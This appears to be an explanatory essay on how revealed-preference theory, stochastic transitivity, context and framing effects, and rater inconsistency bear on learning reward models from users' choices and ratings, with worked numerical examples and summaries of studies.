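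The total in a finite log can exceed the limit by chance. If the true shares were two-thirds each, a log with 100 comparisons of each pair would show a total of 210% or more about 12% of the time. With 1,000 comparisons of each pair, this would almost never happen. Yuichi Kitamura and Jörg Stoye developed a statistical test that allows for such chance results in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016). The test finds the mixture of consistent choosers that comes closest to the observed shares, then estimates whether sampling error could explain the remaining gap. Each chooser in the mixture satisfies the strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP), as *A dual approach to nonparametric characterization for random utility models* (2024) explains.

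The test also works for budgets, and it doesn't require following the same people over time. On Ruth's two budgets, shoppers contradict themselves if they spend more than two-thirds of their money on the more expensive fruit on both trips. If surveys found 60% of a town spending that much on the more expensive fruit at each set of prices, at least 20% of the town must have done so at both and been inconsistent. If the surveys found 40% each time, the town would pass, even if the same 40% of residents contradicted themselves on every pair of trips, because the shares don't show who made which choice.

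### How much more Bradley–Terry assumes

The Bradley–Terry model is a random utility model. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that each response has a fixed score, and the chooser adds a random amount to each score and picks the response with the higher total. If the random amounts are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability of each choice is given by the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers use for reward models.

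Independence is a strong assumption for real users. Someone in the mood for bullet points will probably like two bulleted responses more than usual, so the random amounts for those responses will rise together.

Weaker assumptions, called stochastic transitivity, apply the idea of a consistent ranking to percentages. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time. The moderate version requires the percentage for A over C to be at least the smaller of the other two percentages, and the strong version requires it to be at least the larger. The table shows what each version allows if A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time.

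| Assumption | How often A can beat C |
|---|---|
| Random utility | 40% to 100% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 50% or more |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | 60% or more |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | 80% or more |
| Bradley–Terry | 86% |

The Bradley–Terry model multiplies odds. If A is a 4-to-1 favorite over B, and B is a 1.5-to-1 favorite over C, then A must be a 6-to-1 favorite over C. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) measures intransitivity by how far the real odds depart from this prediction, so by its definition preferences can be intransitive without containing a cycle.

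The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that Bradley–Terry satisfies the strong form. It also describes how systematic violations can arise when options have several qualities and different qualities decide different comparisons. For example, users might choose between two coding answers by length if both are correct and by accuracy otherwise.

Under random utility, the first row of the table, A may beat C only 40% of the time. C is then the usual winner, which completes a cycle. A crowd of individually consistent people can therefore violate even weak stochastic transitivity.

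### Consistent users, cyclic votes

It takes only three users to produce such a cycle.

| User | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Users 1 and 3 prefer A to B, users 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and users 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so the two-to-one majorities form a cycle. Each user's choices would satisfy the strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP), but a researcher who combined them would conclude that the "average user" was inconsistent.

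Something similar may be happening in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' responses. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, examined five sets of its votes, covering text, image generation, questions about images, web search, and an older public collection of chats. All five violated strong stochastic transitivity, which Bradley–Terry requires, and three also violated the weak form. For example, in votes on questions about images, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

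Some of these violations may be noise. In the image generation votes, the winners in a three-model cycle had shares of 52%, 52% and 51%. Statistically distinguishing a 51% share from a tie takes roughly 9,600 votes on that pair. For the older collection, Gharat and colleagues required only that every pair of models have at least one vote, so a few votes could have decided some of the comparisons.

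Even if the image generation cycle is real, it doesn't show that any voter is inconsistent. The three shares total 155%, and a group of voters who each rank the models consistently can produce a total of up to 200%. The voters also judged different prompts, so, as with Scale AI's Showdown, a cycle may mean only that the models have different strengths.

Gharat and colleagues also found that in every set of votes, one model beat all the others. The cycles affected only the lower places, so the overall favorite could still be identified. But the cycles would matter for a reward model, which also has to score responses other than the favorite.

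### Sorting people into types

If the trouble comes from combining people with different tastes, an analyst could try to separate them into groups that each fit one ranking. Checking people in pairs isn't enough. Suppose the log contains one choice from each of the three users: A over B from user 1, B over C from user 2, and C over A from user 3. Any two of these choices fit a single ranking, but no ranking fits all three.

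*Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (Seror, 2026) deals with this by sorting people into groups many times. In each round, the method draws a random sample of every person's choices and goes through the people in random order. A person joins the first group whose combined choices would still satisfy GARP, or starts a new group if there is none. The similarity of two people is the share of rounds in which they end up in the same group.

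In this example, if the method reached users 1 and 2 first, it would group them and leave user 3 alone. In a different order, it would leave out a different user. Each pair ends up together in a third of the rounds, even though every pair looks fully compatible when checked separately.

Seror found a gap of this kind in grocery records from 480 American households over 26 months. Purchases were compatible in 99% of pairs of households, but only 37% of pairs landed in the same group. The households' tastes therefore differ more than pairwise comparisons can show. Family size was the most stable predictor of a household's group, though demographics explained only a modest part of the pattern.

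The groups depend on the method and the amount of data. Seror warns that the similarity score for a particular pair of households changes with the sorting rule, although the broad patterns stay the same. In a second data set of 686 people choosing between lotteries, the gap between the pair and group measures rose from 0.38 with one choice per person to 0.94 with ten, when hardly any two people shared a type. The method also assumes that each person's preferences are stable, so it can't be used to show that they are.

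A developer could use types to train separate reward models for users with different tastes. But options rarely recur in a typical assistant log, so this method would put nearly everyone in one group.

### What a reward model learns from a cycle

When a developer fits one Bradley–Terry model to everyone, disagreement between users becomes a small difference in scores. If 70% of users always prefer short emails and 30% always prefer long ones, the short email scores about 0.85 higher. It would score the same if every user preferred short emails 70% of the time. In both cases, an assistant trained to raise its score would write short emails for everybody, including, in the first case, the 30% who always prefer long ones.

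Suppose the choices in a log form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, but training still produces scores, and they depend on how often each pair appears in the log.

At the best-fitting scores, the model's predicted number of wins for each response equals the number it actually won. If the log contains 100 comparisons of each pair, every response wins 70 times against one rival and 30 times against the other, or 100 times out of 200. Equal scores match those totals, so the model rates all three responses as equally good and predicts a 50% chance for every pair, although each pair split 70 to 30.

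Now suppose the log contains 100 comparisons of A with B, 100 of B with C, and only 10 of A with C. A wins 70 times against B and 3 times against C, for a total of 73. The numbers are symmetric, so the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C. If $g$ is that gap, then

$$\frac{100}{1+e^{-g}} + \frac{10}{1+e^{-2g}} = 73$$

The solution is about 0.63. The scores now rank A first, B second and C third.

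| Comparison | Number in the log | Share in the log | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 100 | 70% | 65% |
| B beats C | 100 | 70% | 65% |
| A beats C | 10 | 30% | 78% |

The model gets the order of A and C backwards because it infers the result from the two common comparisons, and the ten direct comparisons carry too little weight to correct it.

If A and B had been the rarely compared pair instead, the model would have ranked B first, C second and A last. A would have gone from best to worst with no change in users' preferences, only because the log contained different numbers of each comparison. In a real log, those numbers depend largely on what the previous version of the assistant tended to show.

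Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't help when the model doesn't fit the preferences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) demonstrates this with two sets of artificial preferences that had the same best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, though only one set fitted the model. As the sample grew from 128 to 32,768, the learned scores approached the same target for both sets, but the predicted percentages remained less accurate for the set that didn't fit. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) likewise describes a systematic bias toward the closest set of preferences without cycles.

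A developer can at least keep the ranking from depending on how often each pair was compared. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines scores that give every pair equal weight. In this example the three responses would tie under either log, assuming the percentages were accurate, though the tie would still hide the cycle. But ten comparisons don't estimate a percentage well, and an equal-weight score counts that poor estimate as much as the good ones.

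### Relaxing the formula

Reward models can be more realistic if they don't assume the exact Bradley–Terry curve. Suppose 20% of users click at random. Even a perfect response would then beat a terrible one only 90% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model would estimate a modest reward gap of 2.2, however large the real difference was. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) develops methods that learn from comparisons without specifying the curve in advance. They assume only that a larger difference in scores never makes the better response less likely to win.

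This deals with some kinds of random error, but not with cycles, because each response still has a single score and a lower-scoring response can't win most comparisons with a higher-scoring one. The method would also require strong stochastic transitivity, which all five sets of Chatbot Arena votes violated.

General preference models represent each response as a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single score, and calculate a preference from each pair of vectors. With two numbers per response, we can picture the responses as points on a circle, where each point beats those less than half a turn clockwise from it. If A, B and C are evenly spaced in clockwise order, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. With a suitable scale, the model reproduces the 70% shares exactly.

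Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, combine this with an ordinary reward. Their log-odds that response $i$ beats response $j$ are

$$s(i,j) = (r_i - r_j) + v_i^\top W v_j$$

The first part is the Bradley–Terry difference in scores. In the second, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the vectors, and the matrix $W$ makes the result change sign when the two responses swap places. Huang and colleagues added the ordinary reward because a response that beats every member of a cycle can be hard to represent with vectors alone. In their tests on artificial preferences with this structure, the combined model learned faster and more accurately than one with vectors alone.

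Its advantage on a standard benchmark was much smaller. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models pick out the better responses, the best combined model scored 57.6% with a small language model and 71.0% with a larger one, compared with 55.9% and 70.1% for Bradley–Terry. Some of the study's design choices changed scores by about as much as this advantage. Removing a limit on the length of the vectors lowered the larger model's average by 0.97 points in one version and raised it by 0.58 in another.

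The tests with known cycles used artificial data, so these results don't show that real users have cyclic preferences. It's also unclear whether a developer should want to reproduce a cycle. If the cycle comes from pooling three groups of users with different tastes, a model that reproduces it will predict the votes better but still won't show which response to give a particular user. Sorting users by taste, or asking them what they prefer, would be more useful.

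### Consistency as a training prior

Developers could also use revealed preference theory to generate training data. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) tried this in *GARP-EFM* with Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts sequences of numbers. They simulated 50,000 consumers, each making 50 purchases. Each purchase split a budget at random among three goods, and they kept it only if the consumer's record still satisfied GARP. They trained Chronos-2 further on 40,000 of these consumers and used the rest to check the training.

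They then tested it on the 154 people from the experiment about dividing money among three accounts. The average CCEI across all 154 was 0.870, and only 20 of them satisfied GARP. The model received each person's first 35 decisions and predicted the following ones from the prices. The retrained model's error was 31% lower than the original Chronos-2's for the next decision, and 17–18% lower for the next 5, 10 or 15. Over ten decisions, its predictions were more accurate than the original's for 121 of the 154 people.

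The extra training improved prediction even though most of the people were inconsistent. It is much less clear that the consistency of the training data was the reason. The original model had no special training in how people divide a fixed budget. Artificial consumers who spend at random also buy less of a good when its price rises, because the same money buys less. Chronos-2 could have learned this from data that violated GARP. Aguiar and Kashaev did not include a comparison with a model trained on such data, which would have separated the benefit of consistency from the benefit of practice with budgets.

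The retrained model tended to predict consistent people better, with a correlation of 0.456 between consistency (CCEI) and accuracy. Its training may have suited them, but consistent people may also be easier for any model to predict.

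## How wording, order and options change choices

Suppose a user prefers bulleted status reports but sends the wrong format 10% of the time. Any single choice may mislead a developer, but a few dozen will reveal the preference. Now suppose another user has no preference and always sends whichever version appears on top, and the assistant always puts the bulleted version there. The log will show an apparent 100% preference for bullets, no matter how many choices it records.

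Random error averages out as a log grows, but an effect that always biases choices in the same direction does not, so extra data only make the wrong answer look more certain. The order of the options, their wording and the presence of other options can all bias choices in this way.

### What an extra option does

In an invented example, an assistant offers a short summary and a detailed one, and 60% of users choose the short one. The company then adds a third version, as long as the detailed summary but with fewer facts. Hardly anyone picks it, but the detailed summary looks better beside it and gains users. Psychologists call this the decoy effect. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two related effects. In the compromise effect, adding an extreme option makes a middle one more attractive. In the similarity effect, an added option takes most of its share from the existing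 option it most resembles.

| Effect | Shares with two options | Added option | Shares with three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | Short 60%, detailed 40% | Long, with fewer facts | Short 45%, detailed 53%, added 2% |
| Compromise | One page 50%, three pages 50% | Ten pages | One page 30%, three pages 45%, ten pages 25% |
| Similarity | Prose 50%, bullets 50% | Almost identical bullets | Prose 50%, each bulleted version 25% |

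All three effects violate a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the ratio between two options' shares doesn't depend on what other options are available. For example, prose and bullets are chosen equally often at first, but when a second bulleted version is added, prose is chosen twice as often as the original bulleted version. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to larger menus assumes this independence, so it would predict that each of the three options gets a third of the choices.

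Only the decoy example rules out every random utility model. In such a model, adding an option can never raise an existing option's share, so the detailed summary couldn't have gone from 40% to 53%. A random utility model easily fits the similarity example if half the users prefer prose and the rest pick either bulleted version. It can also fit the compromise example, but only if 20% of users like ten pages best, one page next and three pages least, which is a strange ranking. If the three-page version's share had risen above 50%, no random utility model would have fit. Zhang and colleagues' claim that all these effects violate core assumptions of random utility models is therefore too broad.

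A decoy can reverse the preference a reward model learns. Users who saw only a short summary and a detailed one preferred the short one. If a decoy is added as a third option and a developer records each choice as a win over the other two, the detailed summary beats the short one 53 to 45.

Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, built a model that can detect such effects. It gives every pair of options a number $u_{xz}$ for how much the presence of $z$ raises or lowers the appeal of $x$. The probability of choosing $x$ from menu $C$ is then

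$$P(x \mid C) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{z \in C \setminus x} u_{xz}\right)}{\sum_{y \in C} \exp\left(\sum_{z \in C \setminus y} u_{yz}\right)}$$

The standard model is a special case of the more flexible one, so an analyst can test whether the extra flexibility improves the fit by more than chance would. Seshadri and colleagues found that it did in two widely used data sets, and firmly rejected independence in both.

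They also proved that no amount of data can identify their model if every menu is the same size. Suppose people choose *a* from {*a*, *b*, *c*} 80% of the time, and *b* and *c* 10% each. Under independence, people would choose *a* over *b* by 8 to 1 if those were the only options. Without that assumption, any split between *a* and *b* is possible. The same problem arises with the pairs that developers usually collect to train reward models, because pairs alone can't show how a third option would change the choice. To measure that effect, an assistant would have to offer sometimes two drafts and sometimes three, and record how many it offered each time.

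### Position bias

People click more on whatever appears first, partly because they may never look at the rest. Suppose a coding assistant lists suggestions A and B 1,000 times, with A on top 900 times, and users may click either, both or neither. Everyone looks at the top suggestion, but only 40% look at the lower one. Users click A 30% of the time when they look at it, and B 50% of the time.

| | Clicks when on top | Clicks when below | Total | Total after weighting |
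|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 × 0.3 = 270 | 100 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 | 282 | 270 + 12/0.4 = 300 |
| B | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | 900 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 180 | 230 | 50 + 180/0.4 = 500 |

A gets more raw clicks, even though users who see both suggestions are more likely to click B. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each click by the probability that a user looked at that position. A click on the lower suggestion therefore counts as 2.5 clicks. The weighted totals, 300 for A and 500 for B out of 1,000, match the true rates of 30% and 50%.

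Randomizing the order also works. If each suggestion is on top 500 times, A gets 210 clicks and B gets 350, which is the correct ratio of 3 to 5. The developer doesn't need to know how many users look at the lower position.

Weighting requires the developer to know how often users look at each position, relative to the top one. The developer can estimate this by comparing clicks on the same suggestion in both positions. If users click suggestion A 30% of the time when it is on top and 12% when it is below, the estimate for the lower position is 12/30, or 0.4. But this assumes that the assistant didn't choose the order by how well each suggestion suited the request. If it put A on top whenever A was the better answer, some of A's extra clicks there came from its quality. Weighting therefore usually needs some randomization too. It also becomes unreliable far down a list, because if only 1%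 of users look at the tenth suggestion, each click there counts as 100. And weighting can't correct for suggestions the assistant never shows, since they get no clicks.

### Recording the frame

A frame is a feature of the presentation that can change a choice without changing the options. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, describe each choice by its menu of options, $A$, and its frame, $f$. The frame might be the order of a list, the default option, a deadline, or the number of options the person can consider.

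Salant and Rubinstein use "frame" only for information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, so a change of circumstances isn't always a change of frame. For example, users may prefer short answers on a phone and long ones on a laptop because long answers are harder to read on a phone. An assistant should learn from that difference instead of correcting for it.

If nobody records the frame, and the analyst assumes nothing about how it works, frames could explain a person's choices no matter which options they sometimes pick from each menu. So a developer who attributes every reversal in a log to some unrecorded feature of the screen can't be proved wrong.

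Attention causes a similar problem. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's models, a person notices options in a certain order, considers the first $n$, and picks the best of those. Suppose Omar notices short drafts before long ones but prefers long ones. He takes the short draft when he looks at only one and the long draft when he looks at both. An analyst who knows $n$ each time can recover his preferences and the order in which he notices drafts. Without $n$, the analyst can rank two drafts only if Omar notices one first and also prefers it, and the choices don't show which of the two orderings is his preference. An assistant could record part of the missing information by logging which drafts he opened or scrolled to.

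In 2012, Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay showed how to infer some of what a person noticed and preferred from choices alone. They assume that removing an option the person hadn't noticed doesn't change which other options the person notices. If Omar picks draft A from a menu, but picks something else once draft B is removed, he must have noticed B. Since he still picked A when B was available, he prefers A to B. The method requires choices from two menus that differ by only one option, and ordinary logs rarely contain such pairs.

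In Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti's 2007 model, a person first makes a shortlist by discarding any option that another one beats on some basic criterion, then picks the best of what remains. Suppose a user rules out any response more than twice as long as another on the menu, then picks the longest one left. This user picks 180 words over 100, 320 over 180, and 100 over 320. These choices form a cycle and violate SARP, although the user applied one sensible rule throughout. To distinguish this rule from carelessness, an analyst would also want choices from larger menus. A user following the rule would pick the 180-word response when offered all three.

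### Keeping only the rankings that survive

An analyst could keep only the rankings that no frame reverses, instead of modeling how frames work. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes ranking one option above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If Omar picks the direct email over the cautious one in either order, the direct email ranks higher, but if he picks whichever comes first, the two emails stay unranked. Bernheim and Rangel say the rule never overrules choice, and acknowledge that it can't rank every pair of options.

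Requiring that a choice never reverse is too strict for a long log. If Omar has a firm preference but slips 10% of the time, there is an 88% chance that he will slip at least once in 20 choices between the same two emails. The rule would then discard a true ranking. In a short log, the rule can be too lenient, because Omar may have seen the two emails in only one order and had no chance to reverse his choice.

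Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, offer a method that needs only one choice per person. Suppose a company shows many users a direct email and a cautious one in random order. When the direct email comes first, 88% choose it. When it comes second, 48% do. If order only ever pulls people toward the first email, the 48% who chose the direct email in second place would have chosen it in either order. By the same reasoning, the 12% who chose the cautious email in second place would always have chosen that one. So 60% of users choose consistently, and 48 out of every 60 of them, or 80%, prefer the direct email. In general, if $Y_1$ is an option's share when the frame favors it and $Y_0$ its share when the frame favors the alternative, the proportion of consistent people who prefer it is

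$$\frac{Y_0}{Y_0 + (1 - Y_1)}$$

A developer who averaged the two orders would find that 68% chose the direct email. Goldin and Reck note that mixing two frames evenly pulls the average toward 50%. In a Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the emails' scores would be 0.75 instead of the 1.39 that fits the consistent users. Randomizing the order identifies the preferred email here but understates the strength of the preference.

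The method has four assumptions:

1. The frame doesn't change what people prefer.
2. Which frame a person sees is unrelated to their tastes, as it is when the company randomizes.
3. People who would choose the same option in both frames prefer that option.
4. The frame never pushes anyone in the opposite direction from everyone else.

The third assumption fails if users pick a long email in either order because they mistake length for care. The method would then count their mistake as a preference. The fourth fails if some users favor whichever email they read last. The method would count half of these users as consistent supporters of each email, which again pulls the estimate toward 50%.

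Goldin and Reck applied the method to an American company's pension plan. When new employees had to sign up, 49.1% joined. After the company began enrolling them automatically, with the option to leave, 85.9% participated. Under the four assumptions, the default did not affect the choices of 63.2% of employees, and 77.7% of those employees preferred to participate.

The other employees' choices followed the default, so they don't directly reveal a preference. Without further assumptions, the share of all employees who wanted the pension could be anywhere from 49.1% to 85.9%. Groups more easily swayed by the default seemed less keen on the pension. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimated that 75.0% of all employees preferred to participate. A model in which people stay with the default when little is at stake for them gave 69.2%. A developer who learned only from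 users unaffected by order would face the same uncertainty about everyone else.

Labels such as "recommended" can also act as frames. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, consider a fixed menu in which a label can only make its option more attractive. In their example, 70% of people choose *a* when nothing has a label, 45% when either *b* or *c* has one, and 10% when both do. No population of utility maximizers who respond to labels in this way could produce these results. Each label alone draws 25% of people away from *a*. Anyone who switches from *a* when both *b* and *c* have labels must prefer at least one of them to *a*, and would have switched if only that one had a label. The two labels together can therefore draw away at most 50% of people, so *a* should keep at least 20%. An assistant company could run this test on its model-selection menu.

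| Approach | What the analyst must observe | Is it in an assistant's log? |
|---|---|---|
| Salant and Rubinstein | The menu and frame for every choice | Only if the company saves the screen layout along with the text |
| Limited attention and shortlists | Choices from overlapping menus, or which options the user considered | Menus rarely recur, but scrolling and opening drafts give partial evidence of attention |
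| Bernheim and Rangel | The same person choosing between the same options in different frames | Rarely |
| Goldin and Reck | Many people making the same two-way choice, each in one randomly assigned frame | Yes, if the company randomizes the frame, records it and can offer comparable options |
| Cheung and Masatlioglu | Shares from one fixed menu as the labels change | Possibly for a list of models, but not for newly written responses |

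### When there may be no preference to find

Correcting for framing makes sense only if the person has an underlying preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the ratings used to train assistants fail this condition. It draws on a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People give such answers, called non-attitudes, when they have no opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid seeming ignorant.

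Constructed preferences are a less extreme case than non-attitudes, which contain no information about a person's values. The person has relevant views but forms a judgment on the spot from whatever comes to mind. People may choose A over B and then rate B higher, or react differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% mortality rate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that constructed preferences contain some information. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference for A.

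They looked for both in the PRISM and PluriHarms ratings. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people to talk with 21 language models and score the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to them. For *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were. The researchers chose these prompts partly because people disagree about them.

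Ghafouri and colleagues counted a pair's scores as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more. They found inconsistent scores in 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). Their appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, at the same similarity threshold. They don't explain the difference.

Both headline figures include differences that may have been reasonable. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses. In the others, the rater may have been reacting to a difference in the text. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three of these pairs equivalent, and judged that one prompt in each of the other four deserved a higher harm rating. Their classification implies that about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent"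 differences were in the direction they expected.

The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. A rater's scores for the two versions in a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm rating of 100 and a reworded version 0. Across all raters, the two versions averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so adding more raters would not remove the effect of the wording. Individual raters' scores for two versions of a question about security research differed widely almost as often, but those differences nearly canceled out, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3.

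In a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 PRISM cases in which one person scored the same model's identical responses to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement errors such as careless reading, and one as a genuine but unsettled view. In one case they judged to be a constructed preference, someone was asked to score a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive, and gave it 87 and later 54.

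These proportions don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because every case was selected for being inconsistent. The classification also relied partly on subject matter. Ghafouri and colleagues reasoned that nobody could plausibly have a strong preference about a greeting, which helps explain why all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes.

PRISM's design may also explain some of these differences in scores. Participants scored up to four responses to an opening prompt together, so the same greeting may have appeared beside better alternatives on one occasion and worse ones on another. The alternatives could then have changed the scores of someone who did have a preference. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that a numerical scale adds noise to each person's scores.

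### Does the inconsistency change what a model learns?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, filtering out the most inconsistent raters changes whether the majority judges the prompt harmful. Here they measured inconsistency differently, by comparing how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random groups of prompts. Raters below the median on this measure gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the others. But if someone carefully distinguishes mild from serious privacy questions, their ratings will also vary more within the theme, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean unreliable judgment.

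The 18.6% figure also seems to combine the results of two filters. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters. The majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when they kept only the more consistent raters, and for 11 when they kept only the less consistent ones. If the simulations used all 150 prompts, removing inconsistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts, and the changes from both filters add up to nearly 19%. Either number is large enough to matter for safety training, though verdicts change more easily on prompts selected for disagreement than on ordinary ones.

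This evidence doesn't show that filtering produces a better reward model, which Ghafouri and colleagues call an open question. It also comes from explicit ratings. PRISM participants had to score a greeting, whereas an assistant's user can ignore it and type the next message. Logs may therefore contain fewer forced opinions, but a developer who counts every response without a complaint as a success would be attributing opinions to users who may not have any.

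Ghafouri and colleagues argue for sorting inconsistent ratings into psychological categories because different kinds of inconsistency call for different remedies. In their view, a developer should discard or downweight a non-attitude, ask a better question when the wording drives the answer, and keep a genuine disagreement. They acknowledge that developers could instead use a richer noise model, with separate parameters for each rater's reliability and each item's difficulty. They add that the inconsistency in PluriHarms leans toward lower harm ratings, so it doesn't average out as ordinary noise would.

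The argument about direction is weaker than the argument about remedies, because a model with a separate parameter for each rater's leniency could correct for such a tilt. But if a person rates "Hi there!" only once and gives it 100, no model, simple or complicated, can be used to determine from that score whether the same person would have given it 10 an hour later. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing raters 5–8% of their items again, at least 20 items later. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget.

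## Why consistent choices may not show what users want

Showing raters the same items again can reveal inconsistent judgments, but a person can also make the same choice every time and regret it each time.

Suppose Ben can spend a weekly snack budget on potato chips or fruit, and that prices and the budget change from week to week. He always means to buy fruit but spends everything on chips. In any week, he could have afforded another week's purchase only if it contained no more chips than the one he made. His choices therefore only reveal a preference for one amount of chips over an equal or smaller amount. A chain of these preferences can't return to its starting point if any step leads to a smaller amount, so Ben satisfies GARP at any prices, with a perfect CCEI of 1.

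Choices that follow a simple rule pass just as easily. A user who always sends the longest draft never violates SARP, provided no two drafts are equally long, because the choices follow a ranking by length. A more powerful test would only confirm that the choices are consistent. Self-control can even lower the consistency score. If Ben starts buying fruit in some weeks, his purchases may contradict each other.

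### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a party host who finds an empty bowl of chips. The guest who emptied it may want more, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. Their model of this problem divides the user of a content feed into two selves:

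1. A reflective self decides whether to open the feed at all, knowing how the impulsive self tends to behave.
2. Each item the reflective self still wants is worth $\bar v$ on average. The time it takes would be worth $W$ elsewhere.
3. After each item, the reflective self wants another with probability $q$. Otherwise it has had enough, and later items are worth nothing to it.
4. With probability $p$, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. Otherwise the reflective self decides, and leaves if it has had enough.

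The user wants $1 + q + q^2 + \dots = 1/(1-q)$ items on average. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user consumes a first unwanted item with probability $p$, a second with probability $p^2$, and so on, for an average of $p/(1-p)$. The expected session length $T$ and welfare $S$ are therefore

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If $S$ would be negative, the reflective self stays away from the platform, so $S$ and $T$ are both zero. The platform wants to make users happy, but it observes only $T$. In this example, $\bar v$ is 3 and $W$ is 1.

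| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Somewhat tempting | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Very tempting | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| As tempting as the user will accept | 1/2 | 4/5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

A platform can lengthen sessions from two items to three by making its content more interesting, which raises welfare to 6, or more tempting, which lowers it to 3. If the platform keeps raising $p$, engagement climbs until $p$ passes 0.8, when the user quits.

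To see when more engagement means less welfare, let $A$ be the number of wanted items, $1/(1-q)$. The formula for welfare then simplifies to $S = \bar v A - WT$, the value of the wanted items minus the cost of all the time spent. If the average value of a wanted item stays the same, a change that lengthens sessions raises welfare only if

$$\frac{\Delta A}{\Delta T} > \frac{W}{\bar v}$$

In the example, users must want more than a third of the extra items.

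Longer sessions can also leave users worse off when temptation plays no part. Suppose a platform replaces one good tutorial with a padded series, and $\bar v$ falls to 1.5 while $q$ rises to 0.8. Sessions grow from two items to five, and users want all five, yet welfare drops from 4 to 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available, it is either more tempting or, as here, interesting for longer but worth less per item.

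Some temptation may increase welfare. If livelier writing is both more tempting and more valuable, so that $\bar v$ is $3 + p$, welfare rises slightly as $p$ increases, peaking at about 4.17 when $p$ is 0.29, and then falls. If no content is very tempting and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement nearly maximizes welfare.

The model is theoretical and gives no estimate of $p$ for any product. An assistant's user normally has to type the next request. Unlike scrolling, this gives the reflective self a chance to stop. An assistant that ends every answer with a clickable follow-up question is closer to a feed. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. That is often reasonable, but nobody can confirm it from session lengths.

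### The case for trusting behavior

Asking users what they want can also mislead, because their answers may be cheap talk, the economists' term for statements that people can make without giving anything up. Suppose the student who copies the solution every evening says they want hints. They may want hints but give in to temptation, or they may have sensibly decided that a free evening is worth more than the practice and say "hints" because it sounds better. Spending ten minutes rewriting an email is more convincing evidence of caring about it than ticking a box marked "quality matters to me".

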